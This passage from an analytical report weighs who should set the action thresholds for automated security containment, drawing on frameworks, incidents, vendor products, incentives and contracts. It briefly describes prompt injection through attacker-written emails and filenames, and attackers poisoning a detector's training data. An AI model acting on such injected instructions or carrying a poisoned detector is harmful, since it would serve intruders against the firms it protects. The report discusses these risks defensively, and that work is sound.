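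| L2: a person approves each action | Consequence is high or reversibility is low, and there is time for an informed review |
| L1: the software advises, and a person decides and acts | Verifiability is low, and consequence or exposure is high |

Under this rule, blocking an address with automatic expiry is at L3, because the action is often urgent and the expiry limits the damage from a mistake. It is not at L4, at least partly because attackers can choose which address they attack from. If they attack through an address that a firm's customers also use, the block shuts out the customers too, so the envelope should limit how many addresses the software may block.

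Ghanem's examples don't include isolating a laptop, but it would usually be L3 under the rule, because an operator can release the laptop quickly and an intruder moving at average speed may leave only 12 minutes for a ten-minute review. A laptop that controls other equipment needs a separate assessment.

Isolating a production server qualifies for L3 only with tested automatic restoration, and the cost formula gives a similar answer. Suppose the earlier figure of $200,000 for isolating a harmless server came from a ten-hour outage, and tested restoration cuts that to 15 minutes. If losses are proportional to time, the cost falls to $5,000, and the threshold for acting without a reviewer falls from 80% to 9%. These figures hold only if the 15 minutes include the time it takes someone to realise that the server is harmless.

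Ghanem always has people decide whether to retrain the detector. The accountable owner must approve retraining, and an independent party must test the new model on data kept out of its training. An attacker who can influence the training data might train the detector to treat their tools as normal. The firm could reinstall the old model in minutes, but that wouldn't reopen the alerts that the poisoned model had closed.

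The rule has some gaps. Isolating a server during a fast attack could qualify for L3 because it is urgent and reversible, and also for L1 because the consequence is high and nothing independent can check the decision. Ghanem does not say which level takes precedence, though the lower one seems safest. The L3 condition also allows an urgent action that nobody can undo if its verifiability is high, even though Ghanem elsewhere defines actions inside an envelope by their reversibility. Ghanem acknowledges that organisations are hard to compare because each owner sets the cut-offs for "high" and "low".

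### Zeltser's matrix

Zeltser's matrix is a table for recording such decisions, with one row for each security workflow in which an AI mistake could be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row lists how independently the AI may act, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse its actions, and what harm remains possible. It also lists the events that would reopen the decision and the date when the permission expires.

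Autonomy is set separately for five classes of action: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. An agent that cleans up phishing emails might read every mailbox by itself but need approval to delete a message. Zeltser's levels also run from L0 to L4, and the lower ones resemble Ghanem's. In a shorter version for SANS, Zeltser calls the step from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority because the AI first acts without approval at L3. At L4, people still audit the AI's actions on Zeltser's scale but may never hear of them on Ghanem's, so a vendor that advertises "L4" should explain which scale it means.

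An action counts as a Write if the AI can undo every change it made, in the same system and with the permissions it already has. If there is any change it can't undo this way, the action is a Delete. Restoring a saved copy doesn't count as undoing. Isolating a laptop is a Write because the AI can reconnect it. Quarantining a file is a Delete because recovery depends on a stored copy that the product eventually discards. Killing a suspicious program is also a Delete because it destroys the program's memory, which may be the only evidence of what the intruder did.

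That test leaves out the harm done between the action and the undo. Zeltser separately asks how much damage a wrong action could cause and whether someone can reverse it faster than the damage spreads. This defines reversibility better than simply asking whether an undo exists.

Zeltser's sample row for isolating computers uses invented values. At first, an analyst approves every isolation. After three months of accurate isolations, the AI may isolate up to five workstations per incident on its own, but the incident response lead must still approve isolating a server or a sixth workstation. Ghanem's rule could allow automatic isolation of laptops from the first day, because it depends mainly on the properties of the action. Zeltser also wants a track record from the particular agent, which seems sensible given how much models vary.

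Zeltser and Ghanem also differ on who should be accountable. Zeltser's sample row names the SOC manager, who runs the team that uses the software, while Ghanem wants an owner outside that team. A SOC manager will know more about the isolations than an outside owner but may be more eager to shorten the approval queue.

Zeltser is stricter when AI reads text from outsiders, because an attacker can hide instructions in it (prompt injection). In those workflows, high-impact or irreversible actions should need approval, or at least have tighter limits. This could apply to almost every workflow that uses a language model in a SOC, since emails, filenames and web addresses may all contain text that an intruder wrote.

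A written limit also has to be enforced. According to Zeltser, few of the products that agents connect to can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. If neither the product nor a manual check can enforce the limit, the firm should lower the AI's autonomy to a level it can enforce. An agent that works in several workflows should have a separate identity for each, because with a shared identity, the most permissive workflow's limit would apply to everything the agent does.

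Like Ghanem, Zeltser reports no trial of the scheme. Both schemes rely heavily on the undo, and real incidents show how it can fail.

### Mistaken containment

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a faulty update to its detection rules. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) describes how the software mistook svchost.exe, a legitimate Windows file, for malicious code on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. The software quarantined the file, and the computers restarted repeatedly. The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) lists some of the organisations affected.

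The quarantine was reversible in principle, but losing the file also cut the computers off from the network. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, companies therefore couldn't use McAfee's central management tool to undo the mistake, although the same tool had apparently helped spread the bad update. Many fixes that take seconds from a central console take far longer when someone has to visit each machine.

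Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk* reports that about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients who did not have traumas. Repairing the computers later did not help the patients the hospitals had already turned away.

A limited first release might have caught the fault. Microsoft now runs new detectors for automatic containment in an audit mode, where they can record what they would have done without doing it, and then deploys them gradually. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't catch a fault that arises after release.

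One such fault locked people out of their accounts in April 2025. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) quotes Microsoft's explanation. Microsoft had found that its internal logs contained some users' refresh tokens, which let people stay logged in without entering their password again. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, and the cancellation accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. The article's writer found on a Saturday morning that he couldn't sign in to Teams because the system had flagged his account as at risk.

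A man who writes about Microsoft 365 for a living was locked out of his account, looked through the audit log, reset his password and got back in. That is about as easy as undoing a lockout gets, but most users would have had to phone somebody for help. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that mass lockouts hit various organisations and that Microsoft gave users different explanations.

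The cause also limits how much calibration can help. A firm might have found that earlier alerts about leaked credentials were nearly always right, and set its threshold accordingly. But it couldn't have learned from those alerts how often a future clean-up at Microsoft would produce false ones, or that many would arrive at once. A cap on simultaneous lockouts would have helped even if nobody had anticipated the cause.

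Correct containment can also mislead analysts. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Microsoft's software disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise the software had done this. They thought the intruder was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. Microsoft's product labels its actions on the incident page, but analysts may first see the effects elsewhere. Giving AI agents their own identities in the logs, as Zeltser advises, would make the source easier to recognise.

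### Harm before the undo

In a hospital, even a fast undo may be too slow. In February 2016, antivirus software blanked the screen of a monitoring computer during a heart procedure, Healthcare Dive reports. The doctors had to spend five minutes restarting the system while the patient lay sedated, then completed the procedure successfully. Investigators found that the software was running hourly scans and blamed the customer for installing it incorrectly. The software was scanning the computer, not containing an attack, but reversing a mistaken isolation in five minutes would be very fast.

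Losing an ordinary office service can also cause physical harm. Paganini (2026) reports in *The Microsoft Outage Left 15 Hotel Guests Poisoned by Chlorine* that a temporary Microsoft 365 outage stopped a German hotel's email alert about chlorine, and 15 guests were poisoned. This wasn't a case of containment either, but if security software disabled the account that sent such an alert, the warning would fail in the same way, and restoring the account later wouldn't undo the harm.

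Similarly, if software isolates a computer that controls a factory furnace, reconnecting it an hour later may not save the batch inside. Ghanem acknowledges that the framework would need to treat consequence separately for physical systems, where actions often can't be reversed.

Some reversible actions are still unsafe to automate, because they can cause harm before anyone undoes them. An organisation has to estimate that harm, which depends on what the device or account is for. Microsoft currently limits automatic isolation to workstations, which excludes servers, but a hospital may have identical workstations at the reception desk and beside a patient. The software can treat them differently only if someone has recorded which is which.

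### Provoked containment

An attacker can also cause an outage by setting off the defences on purpose. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper for the SANS Institute, tested this against Microsoft's automatic attack disruption. According to CSO Online, Enriquez built a small company network with 18 user accounts and simulated an intruder using several of them. The software disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator's, which left the domain inaccessible.

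High precision offers little protection here. Enriquez really was simulating an attack through accounts on the network, so most or all of the lockouts might count as correct when precision is calculated. Each lockout could look reasonable by itself even though together they shut down the company. Disabling an account also does more harm as other accounts go offline, especially if the last one left belongs to the only administrator who can restore the rest.

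An intruder who controls several accounts can already do a good deal of damage, so provoking containment mainly helps one who wants to cause an outage or keep the defenders busy. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that if customers leave such features unconfigured, attackers could use them to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response. The test shows that this can work in a small laboratory network, but not how often it would succeed against a large company that has set its own limits.

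Microsoft declined to comment on the paper and advised customers to keep automatic disruption on, because even a few extra minutes can make an attack much more harmful. Customers can exclude particular accounts, but Microsoft recommends against it. Excluding every administrator would be a poor solution, since intruders want those accounts most.

A cap of five lockouts would have left 13 of Enriquez's accounts working, but an intruder might be able to choose which five are locked. Administrator accounts therefore need their own rule, such as requiring approval before the software disables one. The firm also needs an emergency account that the software can't disable, with credentials stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the network. It can test this by disabling all its other administrator accounts in a drill and timing how long the team takes to restore them.

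## Who sets the threshold in products on sale

A firm can cap lockouts or protect its administrators' accounts only if its security product has settings for that. Products on sale in 2026 differ a good deal in what customers can set. Microsoft sets the threshold for its automatic containment, while CrowdStrike leaves it to the customer. Blackpoint Cyber, which monitors small firms through the IT companies that look after them, sets it as part of the service. Darktrace lets customers choose whether a person must approve each action, but apparently not how suspicious an event must be to trigger one.

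### Set by the vendor

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption groups alerts from devices, accounts, email and online services into one incident, identifies the devices and accounts the intruder controls, and contains them. According to Appel's *Configure automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender XDR*, the feature is on by default once a customer has set up the products it depends on. Microsoft also includes it in its small-business edition, where owners don't have to turn it on.

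Microsoft publishes a precision target but not the score at which the software acts. For containment, it keeps precision at 99% or higher, measured on data from real use. Microsoft calls this figure "confidence" in its documentation and a threshold in its post about the QNET isolation. Strictly, it is neither, because precision is an average over many actions.

If the average covers all customers together, it may also be a poor guide for any one of them. Suppose the software isolated 10,000 devices in a year and 80 of them were harmless, for a precision of 99.2%. Suppose 40 of the isolated devices belonged to one manufacturer, and 30 of those were harmless but were isolated because its engineers use a remote repair tool that looks like an intruder's. The precision for that manufacturer was 25%.

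Microsoft also decides which detections were correct, by combining machine-learning outputs, correlation across its products, and classification by its experts. Some automation is probably unavoidable with so many detections to grade. But the first two methods resemble the evidence that led the software to act, so the grading might repeat the detector's mistakes. Microsoft doesn't report recall or the share of cases that its experts read.

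Customers can't adjust the threshold, but they can exclude assets from automated action. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exclude user accounts, groups of devices and internet addresses, but advises against it. Excluding an asset has the same effect as setting its threshold too high for any score to reach. A Microsoft spokesperson gave CSO Online slightly softer advice, recommending "targeted, intentional configuration" over opting out completely. To opt out completely, a customer has to open a support case and briefly explain why. The customer still receives alerts after that, but the software doesn't act on them.

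The device settings contain a trap. Microsoft offers five automation levels for each group of devices:

- full automation
- approval required for changes to core system folders
- approval required for changes outside temporary and download folders
- approval required for all folders
- no automated response

The middle three are "semi" levels, and the strictest of them is described as one where "all remediation actions require approval". But Microsoft says in its setup instructions that the semi level lets attack disruption go ahead without manual approval, and it makes no exception for the strictest version. The approvals seem to cover only the clean-up of files and programs, which would explain why the levels refer to folders. A head of security could reasonably choose the strictest version without realising that the software could still isolate a laptop without approval.

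The documented levels therefore let the software isolate a laptop automatically or not at all. None has it propose isolating the payroll clerk's laptop and then wait for an analyst. A firm that wants an analyst to decide has to choose "no automated response" and isolate machines by hand. That setting also turns off automated investigation. It applies only to devices, so the firm needs a separate exclusion to stop the software from disabling the clerk's account.

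Customers have more control after the software has acted. Their staff can release a device or account from the incident page, although in the small-business edition only someone with the Security Administrator role can do this. If the only person with that role is away, a locked-out employee has to wait. Microsoft also warns that scripts some firms run to keep every current employee's account active could reactivate an account during an attack.

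Microsoft also gives customers a searchable table of every disruption action across their organisation. The example queries return the time, the type of action, and the device or account affected. They don't return a score or show whether the action was right, so a firm that wants to measure its own error rate has to review each case and record the outcome.

### Set by the customer

CrowdStrike's AI analyst, Charlotte AI, gives each alert it triages a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation. According to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, Charlotte AI takes no automated response action by default. The customer decides which actions the software may take, under what conditions, and which need approval first. For example, a firm could let the software isolate a laptop when the verdict is "attack" and the score is above some number, but send every server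 alert to an analyst.

The customer sets the confidence threshold. Cristian Rodriguez, a field chief technology officer at CrowdStrike, confirmed in Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* that SOC teams can set it and adjust the software's role to their tolerance for risk. In VentureBeat's *CrowdStrike’s AI slashes manual triage by over 40 hours a week*, Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, describes the software as triaging thousands of alerts and "even triggering responses when confidence is high".

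CrowdStrike lets the customer decide how high to set the threshold, but its product page mentions the score without giving its scale, a default cut-off, or any evidence of calibration, which makes a threshold harder to choose. A firm that wants to isolate laptops when the chance of an attack is above 28% can't tell whether a score of 60 qualifies until it has checked how its own past alerts with that score turned out.

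The accuracy figure that CrowdStrike (2025) reported for Charlotte AI is how often it agreed with the triage decisions of the company's own managed-service analysts, which was more than 98% of the time. When attacks are rare, software can agree this often without catching any of them. If 1% of alerts were attacks, software that closed every alert would agree with a perfect analyst 99% of the time. CrowdStrike doesn't break the disagreements down into attacks that the software dismissed and harmless events that it flagged, though the two errors do very different amounts of harm.

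In the same announcement, CrowdStrike estimates that the software saves an average customer more than 40 hours a week, at five minutes an alert, which works out to more than 480 alerts. A 2% disagreement rate would mean roughly ten disagreements a week. Because CrowdStrike trains the software on decisions by the same team, a mistake that both make counts as agreement.

A customer can also set the rule without choosing a number. CrowdStrike (2025) describes a workflow in which a language model takes the result of triage and determines whether company policy calls for containing the device. The policy might be a sentence such as "isolate laptops that are probably compromised". The threshold then depends on how the model interprets "probably", and the customer can choose between several models that may interpret it differently. The customer doesn't know the exact threshold, but could estimate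 it by running old cases through the workflow and seeing which ones led to containment.

Some vendors publish a default threshold. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage* analyses cases with a severity score of 75 or higher by default. The score measures severity rather than the chance that an attack is real, and it determines which cases the software triages, not which machines it isolates. Still, a customer can review the cases that scored 74 and judge whether the software should have analysed them.

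### Set by a managed service

Many small firms have no SOC. Suppose the payroll clerk works for a firm of 40 people that pays a local IT company (a managed service provider) to run its computers, and the IT company buys monitoring from Blackpoint Cyber. If software locks the clerk's account, it does so at a threshold set by a company she may never have heard of.

Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking* describes an agent the company released in July 2026. The agent watches Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts for patterns such as suspicious logins and inbox rules. When its confidence is above a threshold for one of these patterns, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends the open sessions and logs its reasoning. Cases that don't meet the threshold go to a Blackpoint analyst along with that reasoning. The company reports that containment takes under two minutes on average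 and 21 seconds at the fastest.

Before deciding whether to act, the agent also uses a filter to separate "real threats from noise", which is in effect a second, lower threshold. Blackpoint doesn't explain what happens to the noise, but if its analysts read all of it, the filter would save them little work.

Blackpoint's own SOC analysts set the agent's boundaries, according to its chief executive, Gagan Singh. The company includes the agent in every tier of its identity service at no extra charge (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026). Neither announcement gives the threshold or mentions a setting that would let the IT company or its client change it. A firm with no security staff might have little use for such a setting, but it may still have preferences about, say, its payroll account on payday, and the announcements describe no way to express them.

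Before letting the agent act alone, Blackpoint ran it alongside its analysts until the two consistently matched. That is a sensible test, but the company gives neither the rate of agreement nor the number of cases. It also describes the training data differently in two announcements published on the same day, citing millions of accounts and thousands of breaches in one, and nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches in the other.

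The agent keeps retraining on the analysts' decisions, so its behaviour can change even if nobody touches the threshold. A login that scored 85% in July might score 95% in October and trigger a lockout. Even a small error rate could affect a fair number of people. Blackpoint reports that in 2025 it disrupted a compromised cloud account every 18 minutes on average, or about 29,000 in the year. An agent that disrupted as many compromised accounts with a precision of 99% would also lock out about 300 people by mistake.

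### Approval first, autonomy later

Darktrace's Autonomous Response lets customers choose between Human Confirmation mode, in which a person approves each action, and an autonomous mode. They can also limit the autonomous mode to certain times, devices or kinds of event. A firm could therefore require approval during office hours and let the software act alone at night, when requests for approval would wait longest.

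These settings control when and where the software may act. The product page lists no score that customers can adjust, so Darktrace's software presumably sets how unusual an event must be before it responds.

The software can block one type of connection, restrict a device to its normal behaviour, or isolate it completely. A milder action changes how much certainty the software needs. Suppose blocking one connection costs a harmless user $50 in lost work, compared with $2,000 for isolating a laptop. If both actions would prevent the same $50,000 of harm, the basic rule lowers the threshold from 4% to 0.1%. In practice, a narrow block may prevent less harm, since an intruder can try another route. Even so, whoever decides which actions the software may use also changes how sure it should be before acting.

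Darktrace presents confirmation mode largely as a step towards autonomous mode. It described confirmation mode in an older data sheet as a way to "build trust", and it reports on its current product page that many organisations switch to autonomous mode within weeks. In Darktrace's *Keep the car running*, the motoring club AAA Washington, which calls itself naturally risk-averse, says it started with confirmation mode because it wanted to judge the recommendations first. Darktrace's product page has no guidance on how many correct recommendations a customer should see before switching.

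Darktrace's *Stop the clock* illustrates the risk of waiting with an attack in which the software recommended blocking a suspicious download but didn't block it because it was in confirmation mode. The intrusion continued. Darktrace is probably right that autonomous mode would have stopped the download, but a vendor has little reason to write about the times when an operator rejected a bad recommendation.

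According to the product page, 85% of customers "deploy detection and autonomous response in parallel", but in Darktrace's own survey only 14% of respondents said that AI in their SOC could act independently. The figures could both be accurate, because the survey wasn't limited to Darktrace customers and a firm can deploy the response product and still approve every action.

### The four products compared

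The table uses the companies' public documentation and announcements. A contract may settle some of the gaps.

| | Microsoft attack disruption | CrowdStrike Charlotte AI | Blackpoint Cyber identity agent | Darktrace Autonomous Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the number | Microsoft | Customer | Blackpoint | Apparently Darktrace |
| Who picks the permitted actions | Microsoft, apart from the customer's exclusions | Customer | Blackpoint | Customer sets the mode and limits |
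| Whether the number is visible | A precision target of 99%, but no score | The customer's own cut-off, but no published scale | No | No |
| Whether the error record is visible | Customers can list actions on their own systems, but Microsoft publishes no count of mistakes | Customers get logs, and CrowdStrike publishes an overall agreement rate | The agent logs its reasoning, but Blackpoint publishes no error rate | Darktrace publishes no error rate |
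| Default | On, without approval | No automated response | Acts alone above the threshold | Unclear, though many customers start with approval |
| Who can undo an action | Customer's staff | Unclear, though the customer controls the workflow | Unclear | Unclear |

In these documents, only Microsoft explains who can reverse an action and how. With Blackpoint, the clerk's employer, the IT company or Blackpoint's analysts might restore her account. Before signing, a buyer should find out who would do it and whether they can be reached at night.

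### Why a default is a threshold decision

A product that waits for approval has, in effect, a threshold above 100%, since no score is high enough for it to act alone. Changing the default to automatic action lowers the threshold for every customer that keeps the default.

Microsoft's device security product originally investigated alerts automatically but waited for approval before removing anything. In *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (2021), a Microsoft employee posting as israelcohen announced that customers enrolled in public previews would move to full automation on 16 February 2021, after an earlier change for new customers. The switch kept any automation settings a firm had already chosen for its device groups, so it mainly affected firms that had never chosen any.

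The post gives several reasons: Microsoft's detection had become more accurate, customers could now undo the removals, and firms "left with the default 'semi' level" were at risk while actions waited for approval. In giving the last reason, Microsoft acknowledges that many customers keep the default setting.

The post also reports that organisations using full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed. Some of that difference must come from requests that nobody approved, which supports the change. But firms that chose full automation may have differed in other ways, such as having more malware to remove. The post gives no matching figure for harmless files removed by mistake, so readers can't weigh the extra malware removed against those mistakes.

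Since then, Microsoft has left customers with fewer settings. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes the small-business edition as fully automatic, with no way for customers to change it. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) made automated investigation for devices part of its always-on antivirus protection, saying it wanted to "lift the onus of protection from customers". Customers can no longer start these investigations themselves or see them as a separate type in their records. Microsoft doesn't explain in the notice what happens to the approval levels.

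CrowdStrike's default of no automated response is a threshold decision too. If a firm never builds a workflow, a laptop with a 92% chance of an attack stays connected until someone acts, although isolating it at once would be better under the made-up costs used earlier. Under the same costs, the default is the better choice for a production server with a 60% chance of an attack, because it leaves the server running.

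### Who checked the accuracy figures

None of the four companies cites an outside check of how often its software is right. Microsoft measures its own precision, and CrowdStrike and Blackpoint each compare their software with their own analysts. Darktrace's page gives customers' results, such as a municipality where the software responded to 58% of incidents by itself, but that figure doesn't show how often it should have. CrowdStrike has an outside certificate, ISO 42001, but that standard covers how a company manages its AI systems and doesn't include testing their verdicts.

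Enriquez's laboratory test is independent of Microsoft, but a simulated attack on 18 accounts can't show how often the software acts on harmless events.

A customer can check part of Microsoft's figure using its own table of actions, but a small firm will have too few actions for a precise estimate. If the software isolated 20 devices and all 20 were compromised, the 95% confidence interval for the precision of its isolations would still extend down to 83%. The firm would need about 370 correct isolations in a row to raise the lower bound to 99%.

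## Whether the customer or the vendor should set the threshold

Few firms will ever see 370 isolations, but a vendor with thousands of customers may see that many in a week. This is one of the better reasons to let the vendor set the threshold. However, the vendor has little idea how much an isolation will harm a particular firm.

### The case for the vendor

If a certain kind of attack hits one firm in 500 each year, a single firm would wait 500 years, on average, to see it once, while a vendor with 20,000 customers would see 40 cases a year. The vendor could check what confidence scores those attacks received and how often harmless events received the same scores. A customer can't do this from its own records, however careful it is, because it has too few cases.

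The vendor also learns about new attacks sooner. If an unfamiliar program appears at 30 customers in one morning and proves malicious at the first three, the vendor can set its software to contain the program at the other 27 by lunchtime. A customer that reviews its settings every quarter would change them after the campaign was over.

Firms without security staff probably gain most from a threshold set by the vendor. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute told CSO Online that automatic isolation is most important for organisations with under-resourced security teams. If a firm of 40 people has nobody who could choose a threshold, it may have no automatic containment unless the vendor chooses one.

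A customer's choice can also harm other firms. An intruder who takes over the payroll clerk's mailbox can use it to send convincing invoices to her firm's clients, and the firm's estimate of the cost of a missed attack will probably leave out the clients' losses. If the clients would lose $50,000 on top of the firm's own $50,000, counting both losses lowers the threshold for isolating the production server from 80% to 67%. A vendor that also protects the clients has a reason to count their losses.

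Robert Enderle, an IT consultant, told CSO Online that people respond too slowly to stop automated attacks. That may be a good reason to let software act without approval, but it is a weaker reason to let the vendor set the threshold, because the software acts just as fast whoever sets it.

### The case for the customer

The cost of a mistaken lockout can change from one day to the next. Suppose disabling the payroll clerk's account for an hour costs $200 on an ordinary day and $30,000 on payday, because hundreds of people get their wages late. If a missed attack costs $50,000, the basic rule gives a threshold of 0.4% on the ordinary day and 38% on payday. The vendor could ask when payday is, but somebody at the firm would have to answer and keep the vendor informed as things changed.

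Planned changes at a firm affect the probability that an alert is a real attack, as well as how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the vendor scores a pattern of remote logins at 92%, which means odds of 11.5 to 1 that it is an attack. If the firm's engineers are moving servers this weekend, and their work makes harmless logins of this kind 50 times as common, the odds fall to 0.23 to 1, a probability of about 19%. The vendor doesn't know about the move, so its score will still be 92%.

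The customer also bears most of the loss from either error. Two firms with identical computers might reasonably disagree about whether a day's closure is worse than a 5% chance of a break-in, and data from other firms can't show that either of them is wrong.

Ghanem argues that people should keep authority over the specification a system is judged against, and that current governance rules don't let them delegate accountability. The relative harm of the two errors belongs in that specification, so this is a good argument against letting the software choose its own threshold. But it applies equally to the customer's staff and the vendor's, so it isn't a reason to prefer either.

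The customer's knowledge is often scattered among its staff. The security team may not know when payday is, and the payroll manager may never have heard of the security product. The customer will choose a better threshold than the vendor only if someone collects these facts and keeps them up to date.

### Who gets blamed for each error

Whoever sets the threshold may have reasons to get it wrong. Let F be the cost of containing something harmless and M the cost of missing an attack, as before. Suppose the person or company choosing the threshold bears a share a of the first cost and a share b of the second. The threshold that suits them best is

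aF / (aF + bM).

If a and b are equal, this is the same as the customer's threshold, even if both shares are only 1%. A vendor can therefore have the right incentive while bearing little of the harm, as long as it bears the same share of both kinds. With the costs used earlier, very unequal shares move the threshold a long way.

| Who bears the harm | Best threshold for the laptop | Best threshold for the production server |
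|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of both errors | 4% | 80% |
| Ten times the share of mistaken containment | 29% | 98% |
| Ten times the share of missed attacks | 0.4% | 29% |

It isn't obvious whether a vendor would prefer a high or a low threshold. CrowdStrike offers customers of its fully managed service a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a breach, up to a cap in the CrowdStrike (2021) version. A vendor that pays for breaches but not for lockouts has a reason to set a low threshold and accept more lockouts. But the effect is probably small, because CrowdStrike has insured itself against these claims and reports no material costs from them.

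Outages have cost the company much more. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists related expenses, after insurance, of $60.1 million in one financial year and $117.7 million in the next. Another $18.1 million followed in the quarter to April 2026, bringing the total to about $196 million, not including any lost sales.

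An experience like that should make a vendor cautious about anything that could stop many customers at once, but it gives the vendor much less reason to worry about scattered mistakes. If the software wrongly locks out one clerk at each of a thousand firms over a year, the total harm may be large, but newspapers won't report it and few of the firms will cancel. So a vendor left to itself will probably spend more on preventing mass outages than individual lockouts.

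A vendor that runs the service for its customers also pays the analysts who review alerts, so it saves money by sending them fewer cases. It can do this by containing more suspected threats without asking for approval and by closing more alerts without human review. The vendor also has a marketing reason to send fewer cases, since a low escalation rate, such as the 3.81% that Intezer reported, attracts buyers whether or not the closed alerts were harmless.

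The customer's security team has skewed incentives too. After a mistaken lockout, everyone can see which setting caused it and who approved that setting, whereas most of the blame for a breach may go to the intruder. This gives the team's manager a reason to require approval for every containment. The manager also has a queue of alerts to clear, and nobody complains about the ones closed wrongly. These incentives are likely to make the team too cautious about locking accounts and too relaxed about closing alerts, although nobody seems to have measured how common this is.

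### Attackers who respond to the threshold

The chance of an attack is fixed in the basic rule, but intruders may adapt if a firm changes how readily its software acts.

*Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compares two methods a firm can use to configure its fraud detector, balancing the share of fraud detected against false alarms. Game theory assumes that fraudsters adapt to the firm's setting, while decision theory assumes that they don't. An earlier version of the paper, *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), found that firms usually incur lower costs with game theory, because decision theory often makes the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. When the two methods recommend similar settings, decision theory does as well or better.

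A much simpler model than theirs, with made-up numbers, shows how both mistakes can happen. Suppose an intruder gains $10,000 from a successful attack and loses $2,500 in wasted work if the software contains it. Attacking pays only if the software contains fewer than 80% of attacks. The firm can choose among three thresholds, F is $2,000, and M is $50,000.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless lockouts a month | Monthly cost with one attack | Monthly cost with four attacks | Monthly cost if intruders give up |
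|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 2 | $16,500 | $54,000 | They don't give up |
| Middle | 85% | 5 | $17,500 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Low | 95% | 14 | $30,500 | $38,000 | $28,000 |

If the number of attacks doesn't depend on the threshold, a firm that expects one attack a month will choose the high threshold and a firm that expects four will choose the low one. If intruders respond to the threshold, both firms should choose the middle one, which catches just enough attacks to make intruders go elsewhere and locks out fewer people than the low one.

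van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, replied that decision analysis can handle strategic opponents just as well in many settings. The table gives some support to this. An analyst who wrote down a different number of expected attacks for each threshold would also choose the middle one, without any game theory. The mistake is to use the same number of attacks in every row.

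Estimating how intruders will respond is harder. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan acknowledged that game theory requires estimates of what each user gains and loses, which are difficult to make, while decision theory requires only the probability of an attack. *A game-theory approach to configuration of detection software with decision errors* (Gao, Zhong and Mei, 2013) also allows for the possibility that both the firm and the user carry out their strategies inaccurately. That seems realistic for a small firm that still uses the settings its installer left in place.

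Deterrence also depends on intruders having something to lose. An employee who falsifies expenses risks losing their job and perhaps being prosecuted, but a criminal who sends a million phishing emails from another country may lose almost nothing when one fails. If a contained attack costs the intruder $50 instead of $2,500, attacking is profitable until the software catches 99.5% of attempts, so none of the thresholds in the table would deter them. For attacks like these, the firm loses little by treating the attack rate as fixed.

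Intruders can also adapt by keeping their scores down. If they know that software acts at 90%, they can work more slowly, or use ordinary administrative tools, so that their activity scores only 85%. A single threshold for all of a vendor's customers makes this easier, because an intruder who works it out in a test account can use it against all of them. Thresholds that vary between customers are harder to learn, which favors customer control even if customers don't choose better thresholds than the vendor would.

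It also gives vendors a legitimate reason not to publish their thresholds. They could still disclose them to customers in confidence, but thresholds shared with 20,000 firms would soon leak.

None of these papers settles who should set the threshold, because they model firms that configure their own software. They do suggest that both the vendor and the customer have useful information. A vendor can watch how intruders react when different customers use different thresholds, and a customer can estimate what its own lockouts cost.

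### What the contracts pay for

A vendor's main reason to set the threshold carefully is its reputation, because a typical contract makes it liable for very little. CrowdStrike's standard terms limit its liability to the fees for the product during the subscription and exclude lost profits, lost revenue and consequential losses, even foreseeable ones. The customer also agrees that CrowdStrike doesn't guarantee to find every threat and isn't responsible for those it misses.

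Suppose a firm pays $30,000 a year for three years, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at the $90,000 total. The software then isolates a harmless production server, and the firm loses $200,000 in sales. The firm may recover nothing, because the contract excludes lost revenue. If the software misses an attack instead, the firm is in much the same position. The contract therefore gives the vendor little reason to prefer one error over the other, or to spend money on avoiding either.

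Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who also runs the security company ImmuniWeb, told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, but small customers generally accept the standard ones.

The British telecoms company BT runs CrowdStrike's software for other firms under a contract that divides the decision between BT and the customer. The cheapest package gives the customer recommendations only (BT, 2024). In the middle package, BT takes actions that the customer has agreed to in advance and asks before taking any others. The most expensive package also lets BT quarantine compromised devices automatically.

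The customer signs a policy document that names the devices on which BT may act alone. If the customer doesn't tell BT to exclude a device, BT isn't responsible for the effects of acting on it. The customer must also clean a quarantined device and confirm that it has done so before BT reconnects it.

This arrangement usefully makes the customer think about each device before an attack. But the contract doesn't specify the score at which BT acts, so the customer accepts the consequences of a threshold it hasn't seen. The customer also can't switch packages during the contract, and on the middle package it may request only 15 rule changes a quarter.

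### Delta's suit over the July 2024 outage

The update behind the July 2024 outage crashed more than eight million Windows devices. This was not a threshold error, because the software hadn't mistaken anything for an attack. The resulting lawsuit is still relevant because the court may have to decide who pays when a security vendor stops a customer's business.

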